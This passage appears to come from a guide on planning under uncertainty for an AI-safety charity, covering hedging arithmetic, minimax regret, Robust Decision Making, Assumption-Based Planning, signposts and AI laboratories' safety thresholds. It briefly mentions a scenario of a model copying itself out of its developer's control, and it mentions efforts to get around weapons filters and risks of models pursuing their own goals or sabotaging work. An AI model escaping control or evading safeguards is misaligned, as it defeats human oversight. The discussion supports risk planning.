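To illustrate both approaches, suppose the charity from the earlier examples does AI safety research and depends on one large funder and one AI supplier.

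### The break-even probability

A hedge is an action that costs something now and reduces the loss if a given shift occurs. Its break-even probability is the probability of the shift above which the hedge is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the hedge ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose the funder's collapse would cost the charity $4 million in abandoned projects, redundancy pay and broken contracts. A larger reserve would save $2 million of this, because the charity could finish its projects while it looked for new money. The reserve costs $0.3 million a year in postponed research, so its break-even probability is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 15% a year. A standby credit line, under which a bank promises to lend on demand, costs $0.03 million a year in fees. If it gives the same protection after interest and repayments, its break-even probability is 0.03 ÷ 2 = 1.5% a year.

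The charity's staff put the chance of the funder collapsing at anywhere from 2% to 10% a year. All of their estimates fall between the 1.5% and 15% thresholds, so the charity should take the credit line and leave the reserve as it is, whichever estimate is right.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the prevented loss. Banks tend to withdraw credit in bad years, when funders also collapse. If the credit line would be available only 60% of the time, it prevents $1.2 million on average and breaks even at 2.5%. That is within the staff's range, so their disagreement affects the choice again. Hedges also overlap, so adding one can reduce the value of another. Once the charity has a dependable credit line, only $2 million of the loss remains, and a reserve that prevents half of that breaks even at 30%.

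Other corrections favour the hedge. The larger reserve might also save $1 million if a sudden law stopped a project. If the charity puts the chance of such a law at 10% a year, that benefit is worth $0.1 million a year, and the break-even probability of the funder's collapse drops to (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 10%. A dollar lost in a crisis can also do more harm than a dollar spent today. If the charity counts crisis losses double because they might force it to close, the original break-even probability of 15% falls to 7.5%.

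The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. A 15% chance over three years is about 5% a year, so a planner who compares the 15% with a yearly fee will buy too many hedges.

### Three plans and four futures

Some choices affect the whole organisation. Suppose the charity compares three plans for the next three years. Under the baseline plan, it signs a long lease, hires quickly and accepts an exclusive deal with its AI supplier. Under the hedged plan, it takes a short lease, hires fewer people and keeps a second supplier ready. Under the jump plan, it hires hardly anyone and spends the money on computing power and on projects for much stronger AI systems to run.

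The director scores how much useful research each plan would produce in each future. The scores are invented.

| Plan | No shift | Sudden regulation | Capability jump | Laboratory collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hedged | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Jump | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

To get the regret, subtract each score from the best score in its column.

| Plan | No shift | Sudden regulation | Capability jump | Laboratory collapse | Largest regret |
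|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Hedged | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Jump | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the hedged plan. It uses no probabilities at all.

Rough probabilities can still change the answer. Let q be the total chance of a shift, and suppose that at most one happens and all three are equally likely. The baseline plan then averages 2 if a shift comes, and the hedged plan about 5.67. Their expected scores are

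baseline: 10 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 10 − 8q

hedged: 8 × (1 − q) + 5.67 × q = 8 − 2.33q

These are equal when 5.67q = 2, so the baseline plan beats the hedged one only if q is below about 35%.

This comparison is useful even if the shifts aren't equally likely. If a laboratory's collapse were the only possible shift, the hedged plan would overtake the baseline plan once the probability of a shift passed 29%. If the only possible shift were a law or a jump, the threshold would be 40%. The baseline plan is therefore better than the hedged one below 29% and worse above 40%, whatever the mix of shifts. The jump plan never overtakes the hedged plan when the shifts are equally likely, but if a jump were the only possible shift, it would be the best of the three above 43%.

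With the three-year chances used earlier (20% for a jump, 15% for a law, 10% for a collapse), the chance of at least one shift was 39%. If the charity ignores futures with two shifts at once and divides the 39% among the three shifts in proportion to their original chances, the hedged plan leads by about 0.1 points. Lowering that plan's score in the no-shift future from 8 to 7.8 would eliminate the lead. With a lead this small, the director's time is better spent checking the scores than refining the probabilities.

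### Robust Decision Making

Four futures are few, and somebody had to pick them. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans in hundreds or thousands. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), contrasts it with the usual practice of modelling one best-estimate future. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), its aim is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". An analysis goes roughly like this:

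1. The people affected agree on the available actions, the results they care about, the main uncertainties, and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each plan through the model in a large number of futures, without weighting the futures by probability.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They change the plans to remove the worst failures, and show what each change costs.
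5. They divide the result into actions to take now, signposts to watch, and actions to leave until a signpost calls for them. Then they repeat the exercise with the people affected.

The charity can do a small version in a spreadsheet. It wants to know whether it would survive a loss of funding, but it doesn't know how much income it would lose or for how long. Five sizes of loss (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%) and four durations (3, 6, 9 and 12 months) give 20 futures. The charity's $2.5 million reserve covers six months of its $5 million annual budget, so it runs out of money if the share of income lost times the number of months reaches 6.

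| Plan | Futures in which the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Keep spending as now | 6 of 20 |
| Cut spending by a quarter at once | 3 of 20 |
| Add a $2 million credit line | 1 of 20 |
| Do both | 0 of 20 |

These counts are not probabilities, but they show where the current plan tends to fail. The rule "at least 60% of income lost for at least nine months" covers six futures. The current plan fails in five of them, and in only one future outside them. The director can leave probability until the end of the analysis, and then ask only how likely the charity is to lose that much income for that long. If no funder provides more than 40% of the charity's income, at least two would have to fail together.

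A much larger application was in Lima, a desert city of almost ten million people. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, planned twelve major projects by 2040, costing $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for $400 million. It had projected demand from recent trends and supply from the historical climate. But two-thirds of the glaciers feeding one of its main rivers had disappeared, and climate scientists could not say whether rainfall in the mountains would rise or fall. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the projects over a wide range of futures for demand, river flow and project feasibility.

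They found that SEDAPAL did not need every project to supply the city reliably, and could save 25% of the investment, or more than $600 million. They also found that in some futures even the full set would not be enough. A single forecast could hardly have shown both. SEDAPAL could start with the projects that were useful in every future and postpone others until it knew more about demand and the climate. Kalra and colleagues report that the study also drew SEDAPAL's attention to managing demand and pricing, and helped it win the support of regulators and budget agencies. They were describing their own work, and one of them was from SEDAPAL. The saving is planned, but the method did change a real budget. The World Bank's later *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) used the same family of methods to test the utility's drought plan.

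*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) reports that RAND researchers use the method for water, energy and coastal protection. In these fields, much of the model still holds when the uncertain quantities change. The volume of water in a reservoir, for example, is calculated the same way in a wet decade as in a dry one. A regime shift in AI may make the model itself wrong, and running it a thousand times would not fix that. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a forum post, suggests using existing software to generate thousands of AI scenarios and design policies that do well in almost all of them. That could work for the parts of a problem that a shift doesn't affect, such as the charity's cash flow. To model how governments and laboratories behave after a jump in capability, the analysts would first have to invent the relationships.

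### A proposal for frontier AI policy

The choice of method is unsettled for AI companies too. One open problem listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is which decision-making approaches could support trade-offs, such as those in deciding whether to release a model, when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha proposes applying the thinking behind Robust Decision Making to the safety policies of leading AI companies. The paper argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave out how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. A policy may cover what a company should do when a model passes a danger threshold, but not what it should do when a model copies itself out of the company's control and then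 fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would keep the registry. AI laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

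The organisations would only have to disclose what they would do in each scenario, not agree on how likely it is. This could expose shared weaknesses like the one the European Central Bank found, where dozens of banks planned to sell similar assets in the same crisis. For example, the registry would show if four laboratories' plans all relied on emergency capacity from one cloud provider.

Mengesha says the registry could fail if the panel chooses the wrong scenarios, companies file plans they could not carry out, or everyone mistakes a filed plan for real preparation. The registry also differs from Robust Decision Making, the method that inspired it, which tests plans against a model in many futures. The registry would collect plans for a limited set of scenarios and test them in tabletop exercises. Mengesha has not run a Robust Decision Making analysis, so there is no evidence yet about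 which AI policies would pass one.

### Assumption-Based Planning

An organisation without a model can start from its own plan. RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army from the late 1980s, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly when it turned out to be false. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls these "load-bearing".
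2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail (or more likely, if the organisation would welcome that).
5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway. Here the planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

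Suppose the charity assumes that its AI supplier will serve it until the end of 2028. The supplier's bankruptcy, a takeover or an export rule could break this assumption. A signpost would be the supplier paying its creditors late. The charity could negotiate a contract that requires 90 days' notice of any closure as a shaping action, and test a second supplier as a hedging action.

The charity can take some actions now and leave others until later. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come early enough to complete the action. If no warning is likely, they ask whether the action would still help after the assumption has failed. The charity needs three months to test a second supplier and might get two weeks' notice of a closure, so it should start testing now. It can wait to redesign its projects to comply with a licensing law if such a law would take a year to come into force.

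If there are too many vulnerable assumptions, the planners begin with those that need few resources to address relative to their risk, which is roughly importance times probability. So even this method uses rough probabilities. It also takes assumptions one at a time, because ten of them can fail in 1,023 different combinations. This is a weakness for AI planning, since a jump in capability could itself bring about a new law, and assumptions about both would then fail together. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions for combinations that clearly matter, so planners can consider a capability jump and a new law together.

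The method needs a plan that reflects real choices. When RAND's researchers applied it to a ranked list of equipment the Army would have wanted with an unlimited budget, they found only very general assumptions. The charity should therefore draft its budget before applying the method.

In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, describes how they looked for unstated assumptions. They separated the main document into claims about the world and actions the Army would take, then tried to join each action to a claim with the word "therefore". An action with no matching claim pointed to an assumption the planners had not written down. For example, the Army planned new measures to stop its soldiers firing on each other, so it was presumably assuming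 that friend and foe would become harder to tell apart. Anyone can do this with a budget. A charity that signs a five-year lease for 50 researchers is assuming that it will still need 50 researchers in five years.

The team found 72 assumptions and sent them to 36 Army planning units, of which 30 replied. Most of those 30 rejected the claim that Asia would need the most attention. That claim had entered the document through one person's comment on a draft. Force XXI's greatest weakness was in operations other than war, such as peacekeeping. Its developers had assumed that the Army could always force an enemy to fight, but the planners replied that this assumption did not hold in such operations.

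It is much less clear what the Army did about it, which matters because finding a weak assumption is only useful if somebody has the job of acting on it. The RAND team carried out only the first two steps and left signposts, shaping and hedging to the Army's planners. The method became the basis for redesigning the Army's long-range planning system, but Dewar and colleagues report no change to Force XXI. After 2003 American soldiers in Iraq faced insurgents who avoided open battle, and the Army did not issue a full new counterinsurgency manual until December 2006.

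### Objections to robust plans

Adding a plan to the list can change which plan the minimax regret rule recommends, even if nobody would choose the added plan. Suppose a colleague adds an all-in plan that scores 11 after a capability jump but only 2 with no shift, 1 with regulation and 0 with a collapse. Its largest regret is 8, so the charity would not adopt it. But it raises the best possible score after a jump from 9 to 11. The hedged plan's largest regret therefore rises from 4 to 6, while the jump plan's stays at 5, and the rule now recommends the jump plan even though neither the world nor either plan has changed.

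Adding a future can do the same. Suppose somebody adds a funding boom in which the baseline, hedged and jump plans would score 12, 6 and 9. The hedged plan's largest regret again becomes 6 and the jump plan wins, even if everyone agrees that the boom has a one in a thousand chance. A planner can guard against this by leaving out plans nobody would carry out and futures nobody finds plausible, then repeating the calculation with each remaining item removed in turn. If the recommendation keeps changing, it depends on which plans and futures were listed and deserves little weight.

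Many robustness studies instead measure how often a plan does well enough. This avoids comparing plans with one another, but the result depends on the minimum score the analyst chooses. If the minimum is 5, the hedged plan succeeds in all four futures, the jump plan in two and the baseline plan in one. If the minimum is 8, each plan succeeds in one.

A robust plan can also be mediocre in every future. A plan that scored 6, 5, 5 and 5 would have the same largest regret as the hedged plan, 4, even though it never scores higher and usually scores lower. Planners should therefore discard any plan that another one matches or beats in every future. Even a good hedged plan can have a lower expected score than the baseline plan. If the total chance of a shift is 20%, the hedged plan's expected score is 7.5 and the baseline plan's is 8.4, so the charity gives up about a tenth of its research for protection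 it will probably not use.

A funder with many grantees can avoid some of this shortfall because they don't all have to follow the same plan. If seven out of ten similar charities used the hedged plan and three used the jump plan, their average score would be at most 2.9 below the best available, compared with 4 if all ten hedged.

The most serious objection is that precaution can justify any spending, because the break-even probability shrinks as the imagined loss grows. The charity's $0.3 million reserve would halve a $4 million loss, so it broke even if that loss had a 15% chance of happening. A measure with the same cost that is claimed to halve a $4 billion loss breaks even at 0.015%, and nobody can show that a new kind of disaster is less likely than that. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that some measures that seem unnecessary today will seem urgent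 and obvious with hindsight. That is true of measures against the disasters that do happen, but a planner has to choose before knowing which ones will.

Planners can guard against this argument by filling in the formula honestly. The denominator is the loss that the hedge would prevent, and for many precautions against enormous disasters, there is little reason to think they would prevent half the damage, or any of it. The hedge may also do harm, which belongs in its cost. And because the same money could buy another precaution, the hedge has to be the best use of the money, not just a worthwhile one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) takes a better approach to arguing for national resilience. It compares net benefits at several levels of damage from AI accidents, so readers can see when a measure is worthwhile only at the most extreme level. The investments that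 RAND researchers recommended in 2026 as worthwhile on any AI timeline, such as technical expertise in government, are also easier to defend, because the case for them does not depend on one scenario.

### When expected value should decide

Expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is the better guide when every plausible probability leads to the same choice. This was true of the charity's credit line, and it is true of the baseline and hedged plans when everyone puts the total chance of a shift below 29%. In that case, choosing the hedged plan because it "feels safer" wastes money.

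It should also decide when an organisation makes many small, separate bets. Suppose the charity has 20 contracts, each with a 5% chance of costing it $20,000, and an insurer offers to cover them for $1,500 each. Insuring them all would cost $30,000, while the expected loss without insurance is $20,000. The chance of four or more going wrong is under 2%, and the charity could afford that loss. A rule based only on the worst case would have it buy the insurance every time.

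A single loss that could close the organisation is different, but even then the usual mistake is to underestimate the loss. Suppose a hedge costs $100,000 and removes a 3% chance of losing the whole $2.5 million reserve. The expected saving is $75,000, which is less than the hedge costs. But if losing the reserve would also end research worth $5 million, the true loss is $7.5 million and the expected saving is $225,000, so the hedge is worth buying. Planners who can't estimate the cost of closure can instead rule out any plan that risks closure in a plausible future, then use expected value to choose among the rest.

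In the remaining decisions, the plausible range of probabilities lies on both sides of the dividing line. A planner can use what little they know by choosing the plan with the smaller maximum regret over that range. Suppose the director is confident only that the total chance of a shift is between 15% and 50%. At 15%, the hedged plan is 1.15 points worse than the baseline plan. At 50%, the baseline plan is 0.83 points worse than the hedged plan. The baseline plan therefore has the smaller maximum regret, although the rule without probabilities favoured the hedged plan. If the range were 20% to 60%, the maximum regret would be 0.87 points for the hedged plan and 1.4 points for the baseline plan, so the planner would choose the hedged plan.

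Differences this small also depend on how easily the charity can change course. A plan it can leave after six months needs less protection than one that ties it to a five-year lease, provided it has agreed beforehand what would make it switch.

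## Warning signs and triggers

The option to leave a plan after six months protects the charity only if somebody notices in time that it should leave. A *signpost* is an observable sign that a shift has become more likely or has begun. A *trigger* is the level of a signpost at which people start a response they agreed in advance. As with a forecast, a stranger must be able to check whether a trigger has been met, so "the supplier looks shaky" doesn't qualify.

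### Keeping a track alive

The charity could keep one page for each separate track. For the collapse of its AI supplier, the page might read:

- *Signpost:* the supplier is paying its bills late.
- *Trigger:* two creditors report this within 60 days.
- *Response:* move a tenth of the charity's work to the second supplier within two weeks.
- *Who acts:* the technical lead, or the director if the lead is away. Neither needs to ask the board.
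- *Review:* the first Monday of each quarter. The track closes at the end of 2028 unless the director renews it.

If nobody is named to watch a warning sign, everyone can assume that somebody else is doing it. A closing date keeps staff from spending time on an old sign indefinitely.

Mengesha warns that without steady funding, careful data collection and skilled analysts, indicators become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and 1.7 times between quarterly ones.

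Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model for keeping records. In February 2026 the company set a goal, due by 1 January 2027, of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It later announced that it had finished on 6 October. It also archives goals that it has completed or substantially changed, so readers can see whether it moved a target.

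### Question clusters

Many scenarios describe a world years away, but a planner needs signs that could appear this year. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose deriving these signs from the scenarios. They argue that a set of scenarios usually covers too wide a range to act on, while forecasters can answer only narrow questions and, three to five years ahead, do little better than guessing. They suggest writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario and asking good forecasters for the odds. If the odds on most questions in a cluster rise, that future is becoming more likely.

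One example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". The suggested questions for the triumphant scenario were whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

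The television question shows how a regime shift can make a signpost misleading. In March 2025 the US government put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave. If the Chinese network took the lead after that, the cause might be that decision rather than China's growing strength. *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that short-range questions help only if the events they cover are precursors. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want each cluster to contain diverse questions, so that no single one decides the answer.

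A small calculation shows how changing odds affect a scenario. Suppose the charity gives a strict licensing law in 2028 a 20% chance. It expects a committee to approve a bill in 2027 in 90% of the futures that lead to a law and in 15% of the others. The chance of approval is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. Approval would raise the chance of a law to 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 60%, and no approval would lower it to about 3%. If forecasters raise the odds of approval from 30% to 50%, the chance of a law becomes

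0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 3% ≈ 31%

The charity gets a warning before the committee votes. This is the main advantage over the lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, that US intelligence has used since the 1960s. Precise questions also make it harder to see signs of a favourite scenario everywhere, particularly if some of the answers could count against it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, tried a simpler version with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET broke three scenarios for 2025 into trends, such as rising tension between the US and China, and found measures for each trend. CSET compared the crowd's forecast for each measure with a projection from past data. For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion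 below the projection. Dividing this gap by the width of the projection's 95% range, $156 billion, gave a "trend departure" of 0.9. The average over four measures of tension was 0.6, which favoured the two scenarios with rising tension.

Trade in goods in 2021 was about $656 billion, close to the $647 billion implied by the old trend, so the predicted break in trade was a false alarm. But tension did rise over the following years, which shows the value of using several measures. CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* covered the first 16 settled questions of this kind and found early signs that the crowd could spot departures from trend, but 16 questions are too few to show how often it raises false alarms.

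### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions.

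Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction risk would change depending on whether it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information". A simplified version is the average change across both answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the licensing example, the committee vote has a 30% chance of raising the estimate by 40 points and a 70% chance of lowering it by 17, so the average change is 24 points. A presidential promise would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so the average change is 1.4 points. A dramatic sign can therefore be a poor choice if it is very unlikely to appear.

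The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally good. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

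These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. The sample was also small, and the forecasters made some difficult conditional judgements very quickly. The best question, which was about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response, scored only about 6% of the maximum. A planner who waited for that sign would see it only after a disaster had begun.

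The method took more than 20 interviews, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A small organisation could ask five experts what could happen in the next year that would most change their minds, and use the best three answers.

### False alarms

Like Altman's bankruptcy formula, a signpost that usually appears before a shift can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a shift has a 5% chance of happening this year. The signpost appears before 80% of shifts, and also in 10% of the cases where no shift is coming. In 1,000 such cases, the average results would be:

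| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift coming | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No shift coming | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 135 cases in which the sign appears, 40 are real shifts, so seeing it raises the chance of a shift from 5% to only about 30%. Catching every shift would raise that to 34%, while keeping the 80% hit rate and halving the false alarms would raise it to 46%. Reducing false alarms can help more than catching more shifts because cases without a shift are so much more common.

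A 30% chance of collapse is often enough to justify a cheap response but not an expensive one. If checking the second supplier costs $10,000 and would save $100,000 in a collapse, the check is worthwhile when the chance of collapse is above 10%. If a complete move costs $150,000 and would save $300,000, that chance must be above 50%. The charity should therefore run the check when the first sign appears, but wait before moving everything.

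A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance from 30% to about 77%, which justifies the move. But both signs appear before only 64% of shifts, so a charity that does nothing until it has seen both will miss the other 36%. It should also check that the signs are independent. If two news reports rely on the same anonymous banker, the chance stays at 30%.

Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Staff will accept false alarms more readily if they have seen the table beforehand and the first response requires few resources.

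### Time to respond

A trigger works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ warning time

Suppose the charity checks its signposts monthly, its board meets quarterly, and moving to another supplier takes 12 weeks. In the worst case, the response takes 4 + 13 + 12 = 29 weeks. If it checks weekly, lets the technical lead decide, and cuts the move to two weeks by testing the second supplier in advance, the total falls to three weeks.

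Warning times vary widely. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s almost a year before it filed for bankruptcy, so a customer who took the ban as a sign of trouble would have had time even for the 29-week response. In 2022 the news site CoinDesk revealed the weak finances of FTX's sister company only nine days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Even the three-week response would have been too slow, so a grantee could have relied only on protection it already had, such as a reserve. Planners who expect warnings this short should spend less on signposts and more on hedges.

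### Thresholds at AI laboratories

Several AI laboratories have published safety frameworks that work as triggers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). One of its thresholds, CB-1, concerns AI that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

The main response is to block such help. In October 2024 Anthropic described a four-layer plan: access limits, real-time filters on requests and answers, later monitoring, and quick repairs when someone gets around the filters. It first used its stricter safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not the next threshold, which concerns replacing the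 rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It released a version with biological safeguards to the public and gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted version.

In this case the trigger worked, but the response had a gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with the bioweapon filters off. An organisation therefore has to test both whether its response starts and whether it covers everything it was meant to.

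The threshold for automating AI research has been harder to judge. Anthropic's policy until February 2026 required it, if a model could fully automate entry-level research, to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that capability with confidence. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for each clearly stronger model, so it could start that work without settling the question.

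Anthropic has since changed the threshold. Under the current version, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), AI capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

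METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That week, Anthropic wrote in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thought Anthropic had already met it.

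When an estimate is this close to a threshold, measurement error can determine which side it falls on. If 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there is a 46% chance that the true speed-up is above 2 and a 94% chance that it is above 1.5, so a company that needs to be ready at 2 should start preparing at 1.5. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin of this kind, a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later conceded that it could not make confident enough predictions from its tests to establish one.

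Outsiders also can't check this trigger themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that researchers found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Other organisations therefore need triggers based on what they can see, such as a public statement by the laboratory or its reviewer.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most drastic response, a promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member describes the old approach as tying the company "to the mast". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because falling behind could be bad for safety.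 Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

Anthropic had kept the safeguards it could maintain alone and dropped the pledge that was harder to keep if competitors did not follow. It can still pause voluntarily, and appears to have done so in November, when it delayed training for six weeks. A promise is weaker if the organisation that made it can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The charity could similarly require its board to approve any change that makes a trigger harder to reach.

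### Automatic responses

Sarma and colleagues doubt that capability milestones should trigger responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that a meaningful threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people dispute its significance when AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. They would use indicators to organise regular assessment, without committing anyone to a particular response.

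The best argument for agreeing on triggers in advance is that a response worked out later may come too late. Mengesha argues that without such agreement, companies, governments and infrastructure operators would hold critical conversations for the first time in a crisis, or without knowing how the others would decide. People ignored earlier milestones, such as AI passing exams, but this is little evidence about whether agreed triggers work, because hardly anyone had promised to do anything when AI reached those milestones. Anthropic's biological safeguards are a better test, and in that case a threshold did lead to action.

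The two positions are compatible when only the first step is automatic. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Notification takes little effort and leaves later decisions open. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessment points that work the same way. For example, if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away.

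For more expensive steps, the charity can give a named person a deadline and decide beforehand what happens if that person does nothing. For example, after two signs of a supplier's collapse, the move might go ahead on the fifth day unless the director cancels it in writing. The director can still respond to unforeseen circumstances, but can't block the move by delaying.

### Three signpost lists

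The charity could start with three signposts for each shift. The thresholds are judgements to revise as it learns how often each sign appears.

| Shift | Signpost and trigger | First response | If another sign for that shift appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden regulation | A legislative committee approves a bill to license or restrict AI models | A lawyer lists the projects it would stop | Redesign those projects |
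| Sudden regulation | After an accident or attack, a head of government promises emergency AI rules | Save copies of all data and results | Finish the work most at risk |
| Sudden regulation | A chip maker sells a chip designed to fit just under an export limit | Ask the supplier whether it depends on that chip | Avoid long contracts for that computing power |
| Capability jump | A new model scores six months ahead of trend on a combined scale | Try it on the charity's own work within a week | Plan one year ahead instead of three |
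| Capability jump | A model completes 15 of 20 private test tasks, when the previous best was 10 or fewer | Repeat the test with new tasks | Stop hiring for that kind of work |
| Capability jump | A laboratory reports that AI does more than half of its research | Redo the main forecast | Move money from salaries to computing |
| Laboratory collapse | Two creditors report late payment within 60 days | Move a tenth of the work to the second supplier | Move the rest |
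| Laboratory collapse | The supplier raises money at a lower valuation | Ask how many months of cash it has | Stop paying in advance |
| Laboratory collapse | The supplier closes a service or drops a group of customers | Export all data | Move the rest |

The warning sign for export controls is based on Nvidia's two chip redesigns, both of which were followed by tighter limits. The private tasks should come from the charity's own work and stay off the internet, because companies can train a model on public tests and raise its score without making it more useful.

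A lower valuation is a weak sign that a supplier will collapse. Of the billion-dollar companies of 2021, 10.9% later raised money at a lower valuation and 2.3% shut down. Even if every company that shut down had first raised money at a lower valuation, only 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 10.9) = 17% of such rounds would have come before a closure. A lower valuation is therefore enough reason to question a supplier, but not to switch to another.

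Nine signposts will also produce regular false alarms. If each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a quiet year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%. A planner who wants to add a tenth signpost should consider removing a weaker one.

The charity can watch for shifts that nobody has listed by tracking unexplained errors in its main forecast. Suppose it forecasts its computing costs each quarter with a range that should contain the actual figure 90% of the time. One miss is unremarkable, but two in a row should happen only about 1% of the time if the forecast is sound and its errors are independent. Two consecutive misses are therefore a good trigger for the director to check whether the old relationships still hold.
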